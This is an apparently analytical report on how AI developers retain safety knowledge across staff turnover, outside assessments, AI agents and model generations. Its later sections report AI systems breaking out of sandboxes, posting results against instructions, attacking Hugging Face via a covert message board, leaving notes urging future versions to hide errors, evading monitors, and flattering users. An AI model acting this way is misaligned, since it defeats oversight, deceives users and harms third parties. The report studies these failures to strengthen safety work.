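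Companies do not learn equally from the people they hire. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones and found that knowledge was more likely to transfer under three conditions:

- The hiring firm was less path dependent, meaning less inclined to keep building on its own earlier work.
- The engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew.
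- The engineer worked in an area outside the firm's core technology.

By these criteria, Anthropic may have learned less from Leike than a company with a weaker safety programme would have. Anthropic already had a large alignment team and strong opinions about how to do the work. Leike probably added more by leading research than by bringing ideas that were new to the company. A developer with few safety staff could learn a great deal from one experienced evaluator.

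However, a company needs some knowledge of a subject before it can make use of more. Management researchers call this absorptive capacity, and Song and colleagues discuss it as one limit on how fast Korean and Taiwanese firms could catch up. If a developer had no test suite, no routine for reviewing results and no staff in the same field, a newly hired evaluator would have to build the first two and recruit colleagues before the company gained much. Hiring several people who have worked together might be the quickest solution, but it would break up another company's team.

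### Knowledge that returns to the old employer

A developer can also learn from the people it has lost. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) tested this in the semiconductor industry in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*. They reasoned that an engineer who changes jobs takes skills only to the new employer, but that information can then flow both ways between the two companies. The engineer's former colleagues may stay in touch, and they may pay more attention to what the new employer publishes because someone they respect works there.

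Corredoira and Rosenkopf collected about 42,000 patents from 154 firms. They counted a move whenever the same inventor appeared on patents from two of the firms, which gave 450 moves between 1980 and 1994. They then tested whether a firm cited another firm's patents more often if it had lost an inventor to that firm in the previous five years, looking at each pair of firms in each year from 1985 to 1995 (about 140,000 observations).

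It did, and the result held after they allowed for alliances between the two firms, hiring in the opposite direction, how similar their technologies were and how often one had cited the other before. Allowing for hiring in the opposite direction is important because a hire from the rival could otherwise explain the result.

The effect was strong when the two firms were far apart and weaker when they were in the same region. Neighbouring firms already have many ways to learn from each other, so one more former colleague adds little. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, and their researchers have many acquaintances in common, so OpenAI may have learned little from Leike's presence at Anthropic that it would not have heard anyway. Firms might learn more from moves between California and Google DeepMind's London headquarters.

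Patents record only some of the knowledge that moves, and patent examiners add some of the citations. The dates of the moves are estimates, and when Corredoira and Rosenkopf assumed later dates, the effect was smaller and statistically weaker, though still in the same direction. Two firms might also exchange staff and cite each other's patents because their research is converging. The study's controls reduce this possibility but cannot rule it out.

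Earlier studies found much worse consequences for employers in other professions. When partners moved between Silicon Valley law firms, the firms they left became less likely to survive. Dutch accounting firms faced a similar risk, especially when several people left together for a firm nearby. Lawyers and accountants can take clients with them, and those clients stop paying the old firm. When an AI safety expert changes companies, both companies can use the expert's idea for detecting deception in a model, but the old employer loses the expert's working hours, much as a law firm loses a client.

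Less probably comes back after a dismissal such as Korbak's, because former colleagues may be afraid to stay in touch.

### What the law lets people take

California gives employees unusual freedom to change jobs. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco, for example, can resign and start at Anthropic within days. Contract terms that bar employees from working for a competitor are void in the state, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this has applied even to contracts signed in another state.

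English courts, by contrast, will enforce a non-compete term if they consider it reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had such terms, lasting up to a year. A year is longer than a model generation, so a safety researcher who waits that long may arrive with knowledge of models that no longer matter much. Gardening leave protects DeepMind's commercial secrets, but it also keeps an experienced researcher out of safety work, and neither company can use their knowledge in the meantime.

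Trade-secret law applies in both places. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Employees may take their general skill and experience to a new job, but they may not take their old employer's files or disclose its secrets. California courts have also refused to block employees from taking a new job merely because they would inevitably use secret knowledge in it.

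A developer could reasonably treat much of its safety material as secret, including successful jailbreaks, the training data for its safety classifiers and the questions in an unpublished test. Secrecy can serve safety as well as commercial interests, because attackers could use the jailbreaks, and a model trained on the test questions would get a misleading score.

When an evaluator moves to another developer, the law tends to keep the test code with the old employer but let the evaluator take their understanding of what the results mean. Each may be worth much less without the other, because the old team can't interpret the test's scores and the evaluator has to rebuild the test from memory without copying it too closely.

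According to Obsolete, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements if they wanted to keep their vested equity, which was often most of their total pay. The practice dated from at least 2019 and became public in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. Later that month, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and said it would remove them from its exit papers.

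Some safety knowledge consists of criticism, so a promise not to criticise a former employer can keep it from spreading, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing good technical work at a rival. Another developer or a regulator could use a lesson such as "We had a week for tests that needed two months", but an employee who had signed the agreement would have risked a large part of their savings by passing it on. Former employees speak more freely now, as the resignation essays of 2026 show. They still have to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret, and it's not always obvious when criticism of a safety test would disclose how the test works.

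### Publication and direct sharing

When a developer publishes a safety method, every other developer can use it without hiring anyone. This is the main weakness in the claim that Anthropic's insights will have little effect on OpenAI's models. As soon as Anthropic published its finding that models concealed their use of hints, OpenAI's staff could read it. If Leike and Schulman had made the same discovery at Anthropic and kept it secret, the industry would have gained much less from it.

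A researcher's move can increase shared knowledge if the new employer publishes more. Brundage, who had helped write OpenAI's publication rules, said that some constraints on publication are reasonable in industry, but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. Someone in that position may be able to tell OpenAI more from outside than from inside, although an outsider cannot see the company's newest models.

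Papers, like test code, leave out much of what another team would need. A team that reads about a monitoring technique can copy it, but may not know that it stops working when the model has a long task. People who have used the technique can explain this, so publication and hiring are often more useful together than alone.

Developers can also share information directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Very little is public about how the agreement works or what the companies have exchanged. xAI was not a member, so it may have missed whatever the others shared.

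OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when they tested each other's models in a pilot exercise. Joint testing lets one team find faults that another has stopped noticing. This provides part of the benefit of hiring someone from a rival, without either company losing staff. Felstead also proposes that developers tell each other about incidents and near misses, so that they can all learn from them.

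American competition law may discourage such arrangements. Rivals that exchange commercially sensitive information, or agree to delay their products, could face an antitrust investigation even if their purpose is safety. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. The two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that same year.

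Hiring a rival's evaluator raises none of these difficulties, so in California hiring another developer's safety expert is legally simpler than agreeing with that developer on what the two companies' experts may tell each other. This is bad for safety because hiring, unlike sharing information, takes the expert away from the first company.

### A transfer between two developers

Gan's model can show when a move makes the industry as a whole safer. Suppose two developers have AI models that would be equally dangerous without any safety knowledge, each with an unprotected hazard of 1. Each developer's actual hazard is then e^(−S). If S is 1 for both, each hazard is 0.368 and the total is 0.736. Adding the two assumes that a catastrophe at either company would be equally bad for everyone.

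Some staff now leave the first developer for the second and take 0.2 of S with them. The first developer's S falls to 0.8 and its hazard rises to 0.449. If the second can use everything the new staff know, its S rises to 1.2 and its hazard falls to 0.301. The total hazard is then 0.751, 2 percent higher than before, even though no knowledge was lost.

The total hazard rises because safety knowledge has diminishing returns. Losing 0.2 raises the first developer's hazard by 22 percent, while gaining 0.2 lowers the second's by only 18 percent. Two equally knowledgeable companies therefore have a slightly lower total hazard than one that knows more and one that knows less.

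The result changes a good deal with the receiver's starting point and with how much of the knowledge it can use:

| S of the developer losing staff | S of the developer hiring them | Share of the 0.2 usable there | Change in total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All | +2% |
| 1 | 1 | Half | +6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | All | −3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Half | +2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | All | +7% |

A move to a developer that already knows more raises the total by 7 percent even if all the knowledge survives, which is slightly worse than a move between equals in which half of it is lost. A move to a developer that knows less can reduce the total, but only if that developer can use most of the knowledge (about 72 percent with a starting S of 0.5).

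Who receives the knowledge matters as much as how much of it survives. When a small amount of knowledge moves between companies, total hazard falls only if the receiver's hazard, multiplied by the share of the knowledge it can use, is greater than the hazard of the company that lost it. Safety staff therefore do the most good where the remaining danger is greatest and they can still work effectively.

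If Anthropic knew more about safety than OpenAI in 2024, the moves from OpenAI to Anthropic that year may have slightly increased the total danger, even though the people who moved probably found a better place to do their research. Scandinaro's move in the opposite direction could have reduced it. Both conclusions assume that the two companies' models were about equally dangerous before safeguards. If the receiving developer's models are twice as dangerous, a full transfer between developers with an S of 1 lowers the total danger by 5 percent instead of raising it by 2 percent.

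A developer that has neglected safety may have the most to gain from incoming safety knowledge but the least ability to use it. The third and fourth rows of the table show how much the outcome depends on that ability. A company that hires a good evaluator but provides no tools, computing power or influence over launches could turn a 3 percent reduction into a 2 percent increase.

The example also assumes that the first developer was using everything its staff knew. Superalignment had trouble getting computing power, so OpenAI may have been using only part of what it could have learned from that team. If a developer was using half of the 0.2, its S falls by only 0.1 when the staff leave. If the receiver is equally knowledgeable and uses all of the 0.2, the total hazard then falls by 4 percent.

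Keeping a copy helps even more. If the first developer has documented the knowledge so well that it loses nothing, and the second gains the full 0.2, the total falls by 9 percent. Publishing the knowledge can have the same effect. In the simplest case, the first developer needs to keep or recover only about a sixth of the 0.2 for the total to be no higher than before. Corredoira and Rosenkopf's results make this seem achievable, though citing a rival's patents is very different from recovering a lost skill.

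The calculation is less favourable when people leave to start a new developer, as Anthropic's founders did, because the total danger then includes the danger from a third company's models. *Pathways to AGI* credits Anthropic with valuable safety research but also argues that its arrival intensified the competition its founders had hoped to moderate. Whether the founders reduced the total danger depends on how much of Anthropic's safety research other developers have used, and on how much faster those developers now build models because of Anthropic's arrival.

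People who go to an evaluator or a government institute add no new models. In the two-developer example, if the first developer's S falls by 0.2 because staff leave for an evaluator, the total hazard rises by 11 percent if the evaluator achieves nothing. But an evaluator can work with both developers, and raising each one's S by about 0.105, roughly half of what the first one lost, would cancel the increase. With five equally dangerous developers, it would need to raise each one's S by about 0.04.

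## Records, outside assessors and AI agents as stores of safety knowledge

A developer can arrange to keep access to some of its safety staff's knowledge after they leave. Staff can write it down, outside assessors can learn it by working alongside them, and engineers can build it into AI agents that do safety research. Frontier developers now do all three, but each can fail to preserve the knowledge even when nothing has been deleted.

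### What ten engineers at a space centre wrote down

Some of the most detailed evidence on how written records fail comes from spacecraft software. For *Learning From Software Failures*, researchers interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre. The department supports about 15 space missions and checks the quality of safety-critical software. The researchers chose it because they expected it to be good at learning from failures.

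All ten engineers said they had faced the same kinds of failure more than once. Eight said that lessons were recorded informally, at each person's discretion, and five said that nobody recorded them. Six described losing knowledge about failures through developer turnover, which one said happened every six months. Another engineer said "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds" when a senior colleague left after she joined.

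The records that existed were in an issue tracker, code reviews, meeting notes, scientific papers and a wiki that most of the engineers barely knew about. The most senior engineer had added lessons to the wiki, and also described two questionnaires, one for reviewing failures and one for applying past lessons to new designs. None of the other engineers mentioned the questionnaires, and the senior engineer admitted that people did not use them.

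In practice, everyone asked the senior engineer. Asking one person is quick, and the answer fits the question, so it works well while that person stays. But it removes much of the reason to write anything down. An AI developer that relies on one long-serving evaluator in the same way could seem well organised until the evaluator resigns.

All the engineers blamed a lack of time. Two pointed out that funding ends with the project, but people usually draw lessons afterwards. Others thought coding standards and tests already kept old failures from recurring, although they had just described failures that did recur. Staff were supposed to document problems under an official department guideline of 150 to 200 pages, but nobody enforced it.

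One of the software engineers said that the centre's hardware teams did keep a list of typical faults. The engineers' explanation was that mistakes are harder to fix in hardware than in software. Frontier developers are more like the software department, because they can often patch a safeguard soon after release, so they may have the same weak incentive to keep good records.

Some records worked. When a problem kept recurring, one team wrote a guideline on what to do and what to avoid. People who joined later followed it, so the problem did not return. The guideline dealt with one specific fault, and newcomers saw it, whereas they did not see most of the wiki.

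This small study of one department recorded what engineers remembered rather than how often failures recurred. Two of the ten engineers also co-authored the paper and had supervised the lead researcher's internship, though they did not analyse the interviews. Five pilot interviews in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry gave similar results. The engineers were also researchers who described their way of working as informal, so they are probably a better guide to a frontier safety team than most aerospace engineers.

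### Published frameworks and the law

Safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, should be among the more durable records because they are published. A published document is harder to lose than an internal wiki page, and people outside the company can notice when it changes.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of every other company would have scored 54 percent. The scores measure what companies have written, so a company with a low score may still be careful in practice.

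The study also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification or a log of the changes, so new staff cannot tell whether new evidence or a deadline prompted them. Vague wording causes a similar problem. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, later staff cannot tell from the text what its writers would have done.

The law now requires some of these records. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models used only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what would count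 as one is unclear. These developers must also publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, which should make unexplained revisions rarer.

These duties mostly preserve a developer's rules and its stated reasons for changing them. They do not require the developer to keep anyone on staff who can explain why an evaluation has the threshold it does.

A test can be a better record of an incident than a report, because staff who never read the report will still see the test's result if it runs on every new model. In July 2026, OpenAI made tests from new kinds of failure that its existing evaluations had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). If a test fails, staff will also need the incident report to judge whether the failure matters.

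### What six outsiders could recover from a safety case

A safety case records the reasoning that connects the evidence to the decision, which most other documents leave out. Google DeepMind published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and DeepMind used evaluations to argue that it lacked at least one.

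*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports an outside review of this argument by six people, who spent about a day a week on it for three months and had very little contact with DeepMind. The reviewers were in much the same position as a new team that inherits a document after its writers have left, although they were not studying organisational memory.

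DeepMind's safety case was written clearly enough for outside reviewers to follow its argument and find serious weaknesses. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

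But the reviewers could not find out several basic things:

- whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, or had written it only as research;
- how much harm counted as severe;
- whether the case covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards;
- whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees;
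- how long the case would remain valid.

They had to supply their own definition of severe harm, such as losses above $1 billion from a single incident. A new team inside DeepMind would do better because it could search the company's files and ask colleagues. Still, writers tend to leave out details like these because everyone around them already knows them, and the details are hard to recover once those people have gone.

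How long a safety case stays valid matters particularly for later models. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind's safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and that DeepMind is working to improve some of them because they also make models more useful. They recommended that a safety case state what behaviour would make it invalid. Staff who had never met the writers would then know when to stop relying on it.

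### OpenAI's four agreements

Outside assessors can learn some of what documents leave out, if a developer lets them talk to its staff and see its systems. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, set out the terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people in OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
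- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The two organisations also intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.
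- Goodfire will use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

OpenAI said the assessors could use some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that Apollo can also send questions to versions of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable.

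Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can then explain how the cuts affected those conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain the limits of its work essential.

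These terms are better than those of an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

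OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI, matching a pledge by Anthropic. The November agreements give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she thought only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

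OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams, and that it had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

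The three researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. He still welcomed the work and thought OpenAI had chosen four credible partners, but noted that none of them would check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may well happen, and a limited pilot is a reasonable way to start, but Altman had promised something else two months earlier. The limits could also affect the results. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

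The restrictions on conversation particularly reduce an assessor's value as a store of knowledge. An assessor can test a model without reading Slack, but staff are more likely to mention a doubt about a test, or the real reason for a threshold, in a message to a colleague than in a document prepared for outsiders.

### How much an assessor can remember

At OpenAI's recent pace of a launch every three or four months, a four-month placement would cover about one launch, and Transluce's six weeks might not cover any. An assessor can learn a lot about one model in that time. But the same organisation would have to come back, preferably with some of the same people, to find out whether OpenAI applied the lessons to the next model.

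Apollo Research already has some memory of this kind. It has tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training and studied how models behave when they know they are being tested. Its *Scheming research* page lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with other recent OpenAI models, and tests of Meta's Muse Spark two months earlier. Because Apollo tests models from more than one company, it may notice when a failure it saw at one appears at another, which a developer's own staff rarely get the chance to do.

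The security rules limit how much assessors can take with them. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood worked on devices that never left OpenAI's building. If later assessors have to do the same, they will leave with only their recollections and whatever they are allowed to publish. The people who understand the full report best will then work outside OpenAI. OpenAI will have the report and can ask them to explain it while the relationship lasts, but other developers and the public cannot make much use of what they know.

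Assessors also lose staff. At both METR and Redwood, one person held most of the first-hand knowledge from the summer pilot. A developer could also buy an assessor. Mowshowitz relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down.

A placement could still preserve knowledge if it produced tests that another team could repeat. Apollo could ask the same questions about each later model and compare the answers, if OpenAI let it keep enough of its notes and code. One or two people from the first team should take part in the second assessment, because they will remember which results they doubted.

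### Methods that do not resign

Outside assessors also turn to AI agents when time is short. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days in total at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

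Agents could nonetheless solve some of the problems people have with records. A safety team can store a method as code and written instructions for an agent, which anyone with access can run at any hour. The agent will not resign or join a rival, and many copies can start from the same instructions. It could also search every issue tracker, wiki and set of meeting notes before each test, which busy engineers at the space centre did not do. The researchers who interviewed those engineers suggested a similar tool to warn people about relevant past failures. They added that it would have to fit into people's existing work, since the wiki and questionnaires had gone largely unused.

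However, an AI agent cannot retrieve lessons that nobody recorded, so it would have been of limited help to the half of the engineers who said that their department wrote down no lessons.

AI agents already do much of the research at frontier developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged as of November 2026, and in August it led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was to set the direction. These figures cover AI research in general, so the share for safety research could be higher or lower.

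Agents also have a form of turnover. When a developer replaces the model that runs them, all the agents change at once. The instructions remain, but the new model may interpret them differently or skip a step that the old one performed even though the instructions didn't mention it. Staff would need to check the method again with each new model.

Agents can also pass on bad lessons. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions, telling them to hide from the user both errors and behaviour that broke safety requirements. A developer that lets agents keep notes for later agents needs somebody to read those notes.

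In the worst case that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) sabotages safety tests or influences how the company trains the next model, which could then be both misaligned and more capable. They present this as a risk, not as something that has already happened. But they note that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company could therefore be storing its safety methods in a system it cannot reliably check.

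### Keeping people who can check the work

Even if the agents behave well, staff may gradually lose the ability to judge the agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about one in a million.

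That number is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody could read 50 million transcripts a week and a good filter would send people the ones that matter most. The greater concern is that evaluators would get too little practice, since they learn to judge transcripts by reading thousands of them. One person reading all 50 each week would need more than a year to read 3,000, and an AI would already have selected and summarised every one. That person would rarely see ordinary behaviour for comparison, or a failure that the monitors had missed. Staff also read other transcripts when they test models, so their total practice is greater than this.

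Designing experiments is another kind of practice, as it was for nuclear weapons designers. If AI agents design the tests and interpret the results, safety researchers may get less practice at both.

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the amount of AI-generated work leaves reviewers with two bad choices, approving it without checking it properly or giving the checking to more agents. They quote a frontier developer's admission that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. OpenAI has warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

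The external review of DeepMind's safety case raised a similar concern. In one route to severe harm that it identified, staff rely so heavily on the current model that the company's safety measures weaken, and a later model exploits the gaps. This could happen even if the current model is not malicious. The harm would come one model generation after the mistake, when some of the people who might have recognised the cause could have left.

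So far, this evidence shows that people review a small share of agents' work, not that they understand less than they used to. Pistillo and colleagues work for Apollo, which develops monitoring tools and assesses AI companies, so the company could benefit from the transparency rules they propose. People have always used tools they do not fully understand, and a safety researcher who no longer writes routine code might spend more time thinking about what the results mean.

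Whether researchers get that time depends on their employers. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to cut this waiting time, although people spend some of it trying to understand what they are approving.

Barrett and colleagues propose a way to check for that understanding. Before approving a deployment, the decision-maker would state in writing that they understand the safety argument, and show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers, so nobody knows whether busy executives would take them seriously.

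Prediction would be the easiest part for a safety team to adopt. Before agents run an evaluation, a staff member could write down what result they expect and what would surprise them. After several models, the company could see whether its staff's predictions were getting better or worse. Staff could also run one evaluation of each new model largely by hand, then compare their conclusions with the agents'. This would be slower, but would give newer staff some of the practice their predecessors got from doing all the work themselves.

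## Whether lessons carried over from one model generation to the next

The most direct way to tell whether a developer keeps its safety knowledge is to follow particular lessons from one model to the next. Few lessons are publicly documented in enough detail to do this. OpenAI's are the best documented, because some of its failures were conspicuous and it wrote about them at length.

### What counts as a retained lesson

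A lesson has carried over if a developer identified a failure, said what it would do about it, and later faced a similar situation in which the remedy still worked. A vague promise to take testing more seriously can't be assessed this way, because nothing would clearly count as breaking it. If no similar situation has arisen since, the remedy may still work, or it may have lapsed without anyone noticing.

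It also matters how similar the later situation is to the earlier one. Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) escapes from its test environment through a software fault, and the developer repairs the fault. The repair has held if the next agent tries to exploit the same fault and fails, but if that agent escapes through a different one, the developer has not learned how to contain agents. A developer could keep every repair and still fail to contain each new model, so safety learning compounds only if some lessons help with faults that nobody has seen yet.

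### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that each looked beneficial alone probably combined to make an updated model sycophantic. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying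 related problems such as emotional reliance on the model.

In its first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI focused on the model itself and promised better training, new standing instructions and more guardrails. The longer account added changes to how the company approves models. OpenAI said it would include sycophancy tests in the launch process and would block a launch over bad behaviour based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics looked good. These changes had a better chance of lasting, because instructions written for GPT-4o are of little use once it is retired.

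The sycophancy test did carry over. In its system card for GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI gave the main model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had used sycophancy scores as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so a good result on a similar test was partly to be expected. Its early measurements of real conversations are more persuasive, with sycophancy 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

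OpenAI took longer to commit to testing for emotional reliance. In October 2025, nearly six months after the withdrawal, it said it would add this to the standard safety tests for future models. TechCrunch had reported in September that the company was folding the team that shaped its models' behaviour into a larger training group, so OpenAI seems to have retained this lesson through a reorganisation.

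It is much harder to tell whether testers' impressions now have more influence. OpenAI does not appear to have described a launch it stopped because of them. The remedy depends on managers being willing to act on a colleague's vague unease, and that willingness cannot be carried over to the next model the way an automated test can.

GPT-5 came out just over three months after the withdrawal, when most of the people who dealt with it were presumably still at OpenAI. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can turn a failure into a lasting test, but weaker evidence that it would retain the lesson if the people who learned it left.

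### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In 2026 OpenAI had several chances within a few months to learn that persistent agents can get out of their test environments. One came from the long-running model that OpenAI paused after incidents during internal use. OpenAI had told this model to post some results only on an internal channel. Earlier models had given up in the same position, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer where its actions ran, and then posted the results publicly.

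Besides turning such failures into tests, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, and had seen no serious evasion in that time.

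On the same day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents, mostly copies of an unreleased research model, had escaped their sandboxes during cybersecurity evaluations when they could not solve their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but not in these evaluations.

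OpenAI had run the evaluations with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do. That was a good reason to switch off filters that make a model refuse, but a monitor that only alerts staff could have run without changing the scores. OpenAI later found that the review system it uses in its products, which it had not applied to the evaluations, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

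There were also specific warnings. OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who had it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
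| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff | They let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought down a shared internal service | Security team | It closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and allowed evaluations to resume |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Security team | It began stopping the evaluations and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

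The team in May knew that agents were passing messages to each other. The leaders who dealt with the outage in July knew that agents had damaged a service, but did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI accidentally wiped the board when it rebuilt the service, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

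Staff turnover is an unlikely explanation for the missed warnings, because only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the outage. The problem resembles a weak transactive memory system, in which the people who need information do not know who has it. OpenAI was reorganising its safety teams at around this time, which may have made the problem worse, but in its account the company blames the way it escalated early warnings and does not mention the reorganisation.

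The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight. How bad it was depends on how many alerts the on-call staff received that month and how many turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI does not appear to have published either figure. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

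METR and Redwood Research examined the incident independently but cannot establish who was warned. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, almost entirely from 7 to 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI, which missed the warnings, has therefore provided the only detailed account of them.

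### The September training run

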